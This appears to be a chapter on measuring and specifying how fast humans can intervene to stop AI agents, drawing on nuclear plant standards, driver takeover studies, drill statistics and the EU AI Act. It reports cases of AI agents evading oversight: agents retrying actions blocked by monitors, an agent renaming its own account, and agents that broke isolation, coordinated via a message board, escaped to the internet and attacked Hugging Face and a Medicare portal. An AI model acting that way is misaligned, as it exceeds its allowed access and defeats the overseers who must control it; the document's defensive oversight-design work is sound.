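A designer has to decide much earlier whether a person should be responsible for an action. Nuclear engineers long used an informal "ten-minute rule", under which a design could not rely on an operator during the first ten minutes of an accident. According to Bott and Haas's Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, *Safety Related Operator Action*, the rule had no written basis, and designers often used other numbers. In 1973, an American Nuclear Society (ANS) working group began drafting a standard to replace the rule, which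 became ANSI/ANS-58.8.

The 1976 draft worked backwards from the moment the plant would exceed a design limit:

latest start = time of the limit − time for the equipment to take effect − time to carry out the action

The designer then compared the latest start with a minimum interval after the alarm, which gave the operator time to recover from the initial shock, diagnose the event and plan a response. The draft set this interval at 10 minutes for the milder and more frequent events and 20 minutes for the two more severe classes. The draft called the interval a "time margin", but it is part of the reach time because it covers thinking time. If the latest start fell within this interval, the designer had to automate the action or change the plant.

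Suppose an accident in one of the severe classes would exceed a limit 40 minutes after the alarm. A standby pump needs 5 minutes to restore cooling, and the operator needs 4 minutes to start it. The operator must therefore begin no later than 40 − 5 − 4 = 31 minutes after the alarm. That is later than 20 minutes, so the design may rely on the operator. If the accident would exceed the limit after 25 minutes, the operator would have to begin by 16 minutes, so the pump has to start automatically.

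ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets the minimum intervals that a plant's design must provide before a safety analysis can count on the operator. These intervals are not predictions of how long operators take or targets for their training, so the second case fails even if the plant's operators always start the pump within six minutes. A design that meets the criteria leaves enough time for a slow crew working in difficult conditions.

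The intervals are less well supported than the method. Bott and Haas report that the working group could not justify them with the data it had. The Atomic Energy Commission voted against the first draft in 1974 and suggested much longer intervals, such as an hour. The group later proposed keeping the framework and adding the values once research supported them. When the NRC's fire project team considered using figures from the 1994 edition, it judged the relevant data limited, too broad and probably too conservative for most fire actions.

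ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) already covered the choice between a person, an automatic system and a redesign. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), focuses instead on how a plant identifies, calculates, validates, tracks and documents the time limits on manual actions. ANS reaffirmed this edition in its October 2024 review.

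A company with an AI agent should copy the test and choose its own interval. For example, it could reject any plan that relies on an engineer who has less than five minutes between the alarm and the last moment to press the button. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would stop a project team from assuming a two-minute response to make the schedule work.

### Where the clock starts

In January 2008, the NRC (2008) commented on an industry paper about when operators could back up a failed digital control system. The paper mentioned an action that would take place within "30-minutes or so". A reviewer wrote in the margin, "30' or so from 'what?'" The time could run from the start of the accident or from its first indication. The reviewer also asked whether the figure was the minimum time a plant had to give the operator or the maximum the operator could take.

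The payments company could make the same mistake with "transfers stop within ten minutes". If the ten minutes start at the first duplicate, the deadline is 16:00, 40 minutes before anyone knows about the problem. If they start at the alarm, the deadline is 16:50. If they start when the engineer answers the call at 16:45, it is 16:55. All three readings are reasonable, and a contractor, an auditor and an engineer may each choose a different one.

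The industry paper also shows how assumptions can make a response look faster. It applied a minimum of one minute for each manipulation, a figure from ANSI/ANS-58.8. But it proposed treating several controls as one if they were on the same screen, so opening two valves and starting a pump would take one minute instead of three. It also proposed that diagnosis would take no longer than a manipulation if clear alarms sent operators straight to the right procedure. A reviewer objected that the failure would set off many alarms in succession and delay diagnosis.

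Other fields publish response times with quite different clocks. US rules for mechanical power presses, for example, govern how far a light curtain or similar sensor must be from the part of the press that could crush a hand. They assume that a hand moves at 63 inches a second:

safety distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time

A press that stops in 0.25 seconds needs a distance of 63 × 0.25 = 15.75 inches (40 cm). If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.30 seconds, it needs 18.9 inches. The sensor triggers the stop, so the worker doesn't have to react. The distance ensures the time available is at least as long as the reach time.

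Under a common rule of thumb in process plants, an operator's response to an alarm counts as protection only if the operator has at least ten minutes to respond. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically and may ask the driver to take over. Google has published typical response times for its on-call engineers. A 2017 EU regulation sets time limits for alerts at firms that trade by algorithm.

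| Field | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | What happens if a person is too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power press | Hand reaches the sensor | Press has stopped | Measured for each press, such as 0.25 s | No person is involved in the stop |
| Nuclear plant, 1976 draft | Accident alarm | Operator starts the action | At least 10 or 20 min | The designer must automate the action or change the plant |
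| Process plant | Alarm | Response must be complete | Commonly at least 10 min | A separate automatic system should act |
| Automated lane keeping | Car asks the driver to take over | Car may start to stop by itself | At least 10 s, except in a severe failure | The car brings itself to a stop |
| On-call software operations | Alert to the engineer | Engineer starts work | Typically 5 min if urgent, 30 min if not | The alert usually goes to a second engineer |
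| Algorithmic trading in the EU | Suspicious event | Alert appears | At most 5 s | The firm must be able to cancel all open orders at once |

Only the time for the press is measured until the machine is safe. The trading limit covers part of the detection delay. A company that adopted Google's five minutes as its reach time would be copying a number that covers a much shorter interval.

The figures also have different purposes. The ten seconds in a lane-keeping car are a minimum that gives the driver time to respond, while the five seconds for a trading alert are a maximum for the firm. A specification should therefore state when each period starts and ends and whether it is a minimum or a maximum, as in "no more than 10 minutes from the alarm until no supplier transfer can leave the queue".

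### When there is too little time

If the reach time exceeds the target, the cheapest remedy is usually to shorten the response. The NRC suggests leaving equipment where people will need it, finding a quicker route or dividing the work among more staff. For the payments desk, this might mean a suspend button that works from a phone. A plant may also recalculate the time available if the original estimate was very pessimistic. Recalculating is legitimate, but it is also the easiest way to make a failing arrangement pass without improving it, so somebody outside the project should check the new figure.

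When no realistic response is fast enough, the process has to change.

**Slow the process.** A limit on the system's speed makes sense when each action does a small amount of irreversible harm. The maximum rate is

maximum rate = acceptable loss ÷ (loss per action × (detection delay + reach time + margin))

Suppose an agent issues customer refunds of up to €50 that the company can't reclaim, and the company can bear a loss of €2,000, or 40 wrong refunds. If detection takes 15 minutes, the response takes 10 and the margin is 5, the agent may issue 40 refunds in any 30 minutes, or 80 an hour. At 300 an hour, a fault could cost €7,500 in 30 minutes. The limit will annoy customers on a busy day, but the company can raise it by detecting faults sooner.

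If an action is irreversible but can wait, the system can delay its effect with a **holding period**. The hold must be at least as long as the detection delay, reach time and margin combined. For supplier transfers, that is 50 + 10 + 10 = 70 minutes. With collection at 17:00, any transfer that enters the queue after 15:50 has to wait until the next day. This gives the desk time to stop any transfer before it reaches the bank, even when a fault begins late in the afternoon.

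A hold needs software to enforce it. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave new teams of coding agents the working rules that earlier teams had developed. The new teams scored 25.4% for correct program behaviour without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when the rules also controlled the software that assigned and checked their work. The experiment measured program quality, so it is only indirect evidence about safety, but it suggests that an agent given a written instruction to wait 70 minutes will sometimes not wait.

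The company could move the intervention point earlier by checking each invoice number when the agent adds a transfer to the queue. If this cuts the detection delay from 50 minutes to one, the hold falls from 70 minutes to 21 and the cut-off moves from 15:50 to 16:39. A single irreversible step, such as sending the misdirected email, needs approval instead.

**The system can stop automatically and let a person decide afterwards.** Software suspends transfers as soon as it detects a duplicate, and the engineer then decides whether to resume them. The engineer's response time then determines how long good payments wait, rather than how much money the company loses. If the alarm sounds three times a week and each check takes 20 minutes, transfers are suspended for an hour a week. The company can weigh that hour against the losses the automatic stop prevents.

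The automatic stop also has to suspend the agent, or at least block every route to the same harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) discusses AI monitors that can block what an agent does. They generally block individual actions, and agents can and do keep searching for a way around them. If an agent can retry a blocked transfer through another account, the time left for a human to intervene is still running out.

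A company may have to forgo a system that leaves no time for a person to respond, can't tolerate a delay and has no safe state that software could reach by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions. The company can often deploy a more limited version instead. For example, an agent designed to sell shares on its own could prepare the orders for a person to send. If only the full version is worth having, the company should not deploy the system.

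### The cost of holding agents to human speed

All of these remedies except the last can delay the agent, and speed is a large part of its appeal. *Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that human oversight can impose significant burdens and undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work autonomously.

The total delay depends heavily on which actions need approval. The agent that renamed its own account took 98 actions in 22 minutes. If every action had needed a five-minute approval, the run would have lasted about eight and a half hours, compared with 32 minutes if only the two actions that changed anything outside the agent had needed one.

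*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends a similar division. Routine work within declared limits goes ahead, and people review cases where their judgement affects the safety or usefulness of the result. A request for review can come from a preset condition, an uncertain agent, or the program that coordinates several agents, such as when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. A preset condition is the safest choice for an irreversible action because it doesn't depend on an agent detecting a problem.

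Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking only the agent's final result, though it takes even less effort, misses too much, because AI systems make errors that a review of their output does not reliably catch. Testing before deployment can't make up for this, since nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take. Their argument supports some supervision while the agent runs, but it doesn't require a pause at every step.

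Even well-placed pauses take a lot of reviewers' time when there are many agents. A hundred agents like the one above would send 200 requests every 32 minutes. At one minute each, that is 200 minutes of work, so the company would need at least seven reviewers, with little time to spare. Reid and colleagues point out that the volume of requests grows with the number of agents and that reviewers can become overloaded long before a failure reveals it. A company should therefore recalculate its reach time whenever it adds agents, even if each agent works as before.

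*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) claims that human intervention is impossible at the speed of some incidents. It cites a security company's report of an intruder moving from one machine to another in 27 seconds. A person can't notice a problem, evaluate it, escalate it and act in that time. But the 27 seconds measure how fast the intruder moved, and the time available to respond depends on when the damage becomes irreversible. People may have hours if the second machine holds nothing of value, but the company needs an automatic block if that machine holds the only copy of a customer database.

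The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped it. Railway later added a 48-hour delay, which gives people plenty of time to reverse such a deletion if they notice it.

Noticing that an agent needs intervention may be the larger problem. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in their governance of AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. An unmonitored agent may never produce a trigger, in which case even a long holding period expires before anyone looks.

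*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI companies using agents in their own research measure how long staff take to review and fix an issue after a monitor flags it. Until staff pause the activity, the agents can continue to act, perhaps on the systems that evaluate them. The paper argues that a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but an agent working at the pace of the one that renamed its account could take more than 500 actions in two hours. Several monitors may also raise alarms at once, just when staff are busiest.

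When reviews take a long time, these companies may be tempted to let other AI agents intervene, for instance by ending a job or removing access. A supervising agent could meet a target of a few seconds. It should only be able to pause the work, so that a mistake causes no more than a delay, and a person should decide whether the work resumes.

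## Measuring the reach time actually achieved

Once the payments desk has a ten-minute target, somebody has to test whether the desk can meet it. They need to set off the alarm, record when each part of the response happens, and repeat the test often enough to see the slow responses as well as the typical ones.

### What to time-stamp

A single drill might produce this record:

| Moment | Time | Minutes since the alarm |
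|---|---|---|
| A tester inserts a duplicate invoice | 15:50:00 | – |
| The alarm sounds | 16:40:00 | 0 |
| The engineer acknowledges the call | 16:42:00 | 2 |
| The engineer logs in | 16:45:00 | 5 |
| The engineer suspends transfers | 16:48:00 | 8 |
| The payments software shows "suspended" | 16:48:30 | 8.5 |
| A test transfer fails to leave the queue | 16:50:00 | 10 |

The reach time is ten minutes. A manager who used the time to acknowledge instead would report two minutes, and most on-call software records the time to acknowledge by default.

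The last line matters because the payments software could show "suspended" while another program kept releasing transfers. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which describes an operator who supervised software written by AI agents, reports that the clearest failures were in things the operator could not inspect directly, such as backups, automated recovery and the completeness of monitoring. Confirmation should therefore come from outside the system. The desk could try to send one cent to an account the company owns, or ask the bank what it has received.

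Software should record all the times from the same clock. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes exercises in a simulated control room where observers were supposed to note events on a paper timeline. They gave up because they could not follow four operators acting at once in the first moments of an emergency. The simulator's computer, which checked the switches every quarter of a second, supplied the times instead.

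### Why the average misleads

A response can't take less than zero minutes, but it can take very long if the engineer is in a tunnel or has forgotten a password. Response times therefore usually bunch at the short end, with a long tail of slow ones. A common model for this shape is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. It needs two numbers, the median *m* and the spread *σ*, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. For a time available *T*:

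- chance of being late = 1 − Φ(ln(*T* ÷ *m*) ÷ *σ*)
- 95th percentile = *m* × e^(1.645*σ*)
- mean = *m* × e^(*σ*² ÷ 2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Suppose a desk has 10 minutes available, a median reach time of 4 minutes and a spread of 0.6, so about two-thirds of its responses take between 2.2 and 7.3 minutes. About 6% of a bell curve lies above ln(10 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.6 = 1.53, so roughly one response in 16 is late. The 95th percentile is 10.7 minutes. A monthly report that gave only the mean, 4.8 minutes, would make the desk look safe, because that is less than half the time available.

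The spread matters as much as the median:

| Spread, with a median of 4 minutes | Mean | 95th percentile | Late after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.2 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4.8 minutes | 10.7 minutes | 6% |
| 0.9 | 6.0 minutes | 17.6 minutes | 15% |

The desk could cut late responses to 1% by lowering its median to 2.5 minutes or reducing the spread to about 0.4. Reducing the spread is often easier, because a spare login or a second phone helps most on the worst days. A specification should therefore set its target as a percentile, such as "95% of suspensions take effect within ten minutes of the alarm".

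### Nuclear crews in simulators

Beare and colleagues' exercises are a good source of raw response times. They put 24 teams of operators from three US utilities through ten malfunctions in a full-scale copy of a reactor control room, although some teams missed a few. They wanted to test the minimum intervals in the draft standard that replaced the "ten-minute rule". They timed responses from the first sign of trouble to the first significant action, so the results leave out the time the plant needed to become safe.

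Geometric mean times ranged from 7 seconds for damaged fuel to 185 seconds for a loss of condenser vacuum, which at first showed only as a slow fall in electrical output. The geometric mean is less sensitive to a few very long times than the ordinary mean.

Response times varied widely between teams that faced the same fault. For a leaking condenser tube, the fastest of 21 recorded teams acted after 15 seconds and the slowest after 299. The geometric mean was 75 seconds and the ordinary mean 100. The spread, calculated from the individual times, is about 0.8 for this fault and 0.4 for the loss of vacuum, so the 0.6 in the worked example is plausible.

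The draft standard allowed longer intervals for severe events on the assumption that stress and unfamiliarity would slow operators down. Beare and colleagues found that response times generally fell within the allowed intervals but did not vary systematically with severity. Damaged fuel, the only event in the most severe class, was among the faults that teams responded to fastest. The clarity of the signal may affect response time more than the severity of the event. The limited data on omissions also suggested that teams left out more than 5% of the required actions, which would be missed by measuring only the time to the first action.

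Later researchers turned such measurements into time-reliability curves, which show the probability that the crew has not yet responded correctly at each moment after the signal. *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (Weston, Whitehead and Graves, 1987) presents ten of these curves, built from drills on the simulator for the LaSalle nuclear plant. An analyst picks the curve for the type of action, reads off the chance that the crew will fail to diagnose the problem in time, and combines this with the chance of a mistake in carrying out the action. If these chances are 6% and 2%, the overall chance of failure is 1 − 0.94 × 0.98, or about 8%.

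Weston and colleagues first tried to build the curves by sorting actions by difficulty. They asked instructors and operators to rate nine drills, but the ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to how long crews took. They then grouped actions that were similar in operation, checked statistically whether the times in each group belonged together, and fitted lognormal curves to them. Some groups had few measurements, and the researchers recommended further work on how behaviour in a simulator differs from behaviour in an accident. The failure of the difficulty ratings is a good reason for a company to time a stop instead of asking its engineers how hard one would be.

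The curves cover diagnosis only. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, is the final report of the research programme that included the 24-team exercises. It proposed a computer model of something closer to reach time. The model's output was a probability distribution for the time to complete an action *correctly*, allowing for omissions, wrong actions and recovery from them.

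### Drivers who have to take over

Researchers have measured human responses to automation most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's 2025 review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Almost all the studies in the 2019 analysis took place in driving simulators, and many had only about 20 participants.

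Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing something visual, such as reading. A conversation made less difference. In one experiment in the newer review, young drivers in light traffic took an average of 2.58 seconds without a phone conversation and 2.76 seconds during one. Dense traffic slowed them more, to 3.52 seconds without a conversation. In another experiment, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times were lognormal, one in 20 would have needed at least 7.8 seconds, and about 8% would have missed a seven-second deadline, one of the deadlines experimenters have used most often.

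Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation rose together, so conditions that slowed drivers also made them less predictable. Ten of the studies reported only medians, which the researchers converted to means by multiplying by 1.123, a mean-to-median ratio taken from 14 studies that reported both. In a lognormal distribution, that ratio corresponds to a spread of about 0.48, which is within the range of the two nuclear examples.

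How long people take also depends on how long they think they have. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for deadlines of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A payments desk that practises with an hour to spare will therefore probably record longer times than it would under a ten-minute deadline. Practice that underestimates reach time is more dangerous than practice that overestimates it. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers also get worse when the deadline is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer.

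A designer can learn little from published average takeover times about the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review which found that most reporting still relied on means, and other work showing that takeover time alone does not determine whether a takeover is safe. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake by more than 10%, but a driver can do either within two seconds and still hit the obstacle.

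Results from real roads may also differ. In data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the research literature. The drivers and situations were not matched, so this doesn't show that simulators make people slow, but the gap is large enough that a company should measure its own staff on its own system.

### How many drills are enough

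If each response is on time with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* responses are on time is *rⁿ*. For *r* = 0.95 and *n* = 59, this is 4.8%, so a desk with a reliability below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of passing 59 drills in a row. Statisticians therefore say that 59 successes without a failure demonstrate 95% reliability with 95% confidence.

Most organisations run far fewer drills. The highest failure rate that *n* clean drills leave open, at the same confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

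| Drills, all on time | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The desk in the worked example, which is late 6% of the time, has a 27% chance of completing 20 drills without a late response. If the company plans for 59 drills and one response is late, it can't run another 59 and report only those. A plan that allows one late response needs 93 drills from the start.

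Recording the times gives more information than recording only passes and failures. Suppose 20 drills have a median of 4 minutes, and the natural logs of their times have a standard deviation of 0.6. The best estimate of the 95th percentile is 10.7 minutes, but both inputs are uncertain after so few drills. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the figure to about 17 minutes, and the company can be 95% confident that 95% of responses will finish within that time. This calculation assumes the times are still lognormal in the tail, where 20 drills provide almost no data.

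At one drill a month, 59 drills take almost five years, and by then the staff and the system will have changed. If the company runs short drills weekly, 59 take about 14 months, and it can also count real alarms if it time-stamps them in the same way. It can also automate part of the response, such as suspending transfers, and test that program thousands of times overnight. The human drills can then focus on whether the engineer answers and decides.

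The drills must also resemble the conditions the desk will face. If one engineer passes all 59 drills on Tuesday mornings, the results are evidence only about that engineer at that time. If alarms are equally likely at any hour, about 45 of the 59 drills should fall outside a 40-hour working week.

### Surprise, silence and change

People who know that a drill is coming respond faster. In the nuclear exercises, eight teams dealt with a feedwater fault before its alarm sounded, about eight seconds after the fault began. Beare and colleagues attributed this to the alertness of simulator operators, who expect something to go wrong at any minute, and thought that fewer crews would do it in a working plant. The teams also had four or five members, while two or three people usually ran a unit. Similarly, drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were quicker the next time.

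Announced drills are useful for teaching the procedure and finding broken logins, but only unannounced drills can measure how long it takes to reach an engineer who is asleep or in a meeting. The company should report the two sets of times separately and compare the unannounced ones with the target. An unannounced drill needs a safe scenario, such as duplicate payments between the company's own accounts, and one informed person who can call it off if a real alarm arrives.

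Some engineers will never respond, and their missing times can badly distort the results. Suppose 100 alarms go out and engineers answer 90 of them, with the same median of 4 minutes and spread of 0.6. With the ten missing times deleted, the desk appears to be late 6% of the time. Counting them as late raises that to about 16%. The median rises only from 4.0 to 4.3 minutes, but the 95th percentile no longer exists because one alarm in ten never gets an answer. Testers should therefore record each missing time as "longer than 30 minutes", or however long they waited.

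The same applies when the default takes over. If nobody answers and the system suspends transfers by itself, the log should show both that the company reached its safe state and that the engineer missed the alarm.

Any change that could affect the response weakens the earlier evidence. A new phone system might slow the call, a new model might produce less familiar faults, and a new rota brings in people who have never been tested. If only the phone system has changed, the company can test the calls intensively and keep its measurements of the later steps. After a major change, five drills without a failure rule out only a failure rate above 45%, so the company should keep extra safeguards, such as a longer holding period, until it has run more drills.

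### Faults that nobody notices

A drill that begins with an alarm measures how people respond after they have been alerted. Many faults set off no alarm, so the overseer must notice that something is wrong before they can respond.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

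In one task, for example, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance equal to the charge instead of zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not have revealed the error.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced where the others went wrong:

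| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by another route |

Almost everyone checked something, so a log of activity would have made the oversight look adequate. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on their screens and misread it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their first-round results, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence did not become more accurate.

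Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This is a correlation, and dealing with a defect after finding it also takes time. Still, a company that rewards overseers for quick decisions may discourage the behaviour that catches faults.

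A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, a test held just after an incident will make the overseers look more careful than they usually are.

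The 39% figure should not be applied to other jobs, because the tasks were short and artificial and success ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest. More experienced programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. The study best supports the conclusion that confidence and visible effort are poor substitutes for a test using known faults.

The chance of preventing a loss is roughly the chance of noticing the fault multiplied by the chance of then acting in time. If overseers notice 39% of faults and act in time on 94% of those, they prevent about 37% of the losses. Making every response instant would raise this only to 39%, while noticing 80% of faults would raise it to 75%. A company in this position should spend money on better checks before it spends on faster responses.

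Asking AI agents to notice errors doesn't guarantee that they will, either. In 72% of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These agents were mostly doing the task rather than auditing it, so a separate monitor might do better, but it would need the same kind of test.

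Some drills should start with a silent fault instead of an alarm. The tester inserts a wrong invoice among normal ones, records whether anyone finds it, and measures the detection delay and the reach time separately. An invoice that nobody finds before the bank collects the payment counts as a failure, even though there is no response time to record.

### Two timelines from 2026

Real incidents can supply the same measurements, provided that somebody records the right moments. For the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 allows a partial reconstruction:

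| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who caused it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

Attribution therefore came four days after the disclosure but nine days after the start of the attack.

Even the starting point for measuring reach time depends on which problem is being measured. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, set up a message board and broke out to the internet, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's problem began with the attack, but OpenAI's began when the agents first made contact with one another, which happened on or before 11 July.

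It is also hard to establish when the stop happened. If Hugging Face's defenders ended the attack on 13 July, their detection delay and reach time together came to no more than three days. The dates don't show how much of that was detection delay and how much was reach time, so we can't tell from them whether Hugging Face needed better alarms or a faster response. For OpenAI, the latest reasonable trigger is the disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI then took at least four days to start containing the agents, and its reach time also includes however long containment took. If one of its own monitors raised an alert before the disclosure, its reach time was longer still.

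Early accounts of an incident can be wrong about both what happened and when. The first public account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective, and the reports of late August replaced that account. A reconstructed timeline should show the date it was written and be open to correction.

The case of Australia's Medicare portal, which gives access to the national health insurance scheme, involved much longer delays. The access took place in June 2026, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it from outside in September. Even dates as rough as these set limits on the intervals:

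| Interval | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Access until OpenAI knew | 32 days | 91 days |
| OpenAI knew until the government was told | 1 day | 60 days |
| Access until the government was told | 63 days | 121 days |

The middle interval could be a prompt warning or a two-month silence, and the exact days are needed to tell which. The months also don't show when the access ended or when the portal was back in a safe state, so they give no reach time for either organisation. Unless the government's own monitoring had detected something earlier, its detection delay was at least 63 days, so even a team that could close the portal within five minutes would have started two months late.

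## What laws and standards require a specification to say

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system, but it sets no time limit for doing so. Most other AI laws impose no binding duty to stop a system. A company that wants a complete specification therefore has to add the fields the law leaves out.

### Which systems the EU rules cover, and when

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains. Or its intended use may fall within one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education or the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by what they do. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, and one that reads invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk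 if it also assesses creditworthiness. The payments agent would therefore probably fall outside the Act's oversight rules, but the rules would apply if the company later used it to decide which individual customers may buy on credit.

The oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the heavy burden on companies that led to the change mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards and of the national bodies meant to supervise compliance. It also clarifies that software intended solely for convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function.

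### Article 14 and the ability to stop

Article 14 imposes duties mainly on the provider, the company that places the system on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the assigned overseers understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

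The Act does not define a safe state. Perez points out that whether an AI agent has reached one depends on which of its parts somebody stopped and what they preserved at each step. A buyer can partly make up for the missing definition through the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. The payments company could refuse to buy an agent unless those instructions specify the state it enters after a stop and how long it takes to reach it.

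When the overseer disagrees with the system, Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to override its output. But it has no rule for when the overseer wants to stop the system and their manager wants it to continue.

Article 14(5) adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by face recognition. The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so the exception covers some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

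If one reviewer confirms a match and the other refuses, the organisation cannot act yet, but Article 14(5) does not expressly forbid it from asking a third person. Suppose each reviewer independently confirms 10% of false matches. Two reviewers will both confirm a false match 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If a third decides whenever the first two differ, the figure rises to 2.8%, because confirmation by any two of the three is then enough. A specification should state whether a refusal is final. It also needs a deadline for the second reviewer, since Article 14(5) sets none.

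### Article 26 and the duty to suspend

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This covers much of the "owner" field, but does not specify the hours when someone must be available or which of several overseers must act.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when used as instructed must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must inform them "without undue delay", but the article sets no time for suspending use. A court might well expect the deployer to suspend use at least as quickly as it informs the authorities.

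Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the company that has to stop also decides whether the condition is met. The provider writes the instructions used as the reference point, and the deployer gets no independent way to find risks that those instructions omit. A written threshold would help, such as "suspend if the error rate for any group exceeds 5% in a week".

The Act's numerical deadlines concern reporting and correction. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or certain other serious incidents. An authority that finds a risky system can give its operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. These limits would not help a payments desk that has 20 minutes to intervene before the bank collects.

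| Field | EU AI Act | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Competent, trained and authorised people (Article 26) | Names, hours, and who acts if several may |
| Trigger | Reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk (26) | A threshold somebody can measure |
| Permitted action | Override, reverse, intervene or stop (14); suspend use (26) | Which action suits which fault |
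| Reversible states | No list required | The whole list |
| Safe state | "A safe state" (14) | What that state is |
| Disagreement procedure | Two confirmations for remote identification (14(5)) | Every other dispute |
| Default if nobody answers | No action on an unconfirmed identification (14(5)) | Every other case |
| Reach time | None | The target and how to test it |
| Restart rule | None | Who may restart, and on what evidence |

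Several organisations may have to act before an agent stops, and the Act connects them mainly through a chain of notifications. According to Perez, none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, also takes on the provider's duties, but it may be unable to perform them if the original developer still operates the underlying model. The developer must then give the new provider reasonable technical access, but only for assessing compliance, not for helping to stop the system. The new provider should therefore include a stop procedure, with a response time, in its contract with the developer.

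### What the standards add

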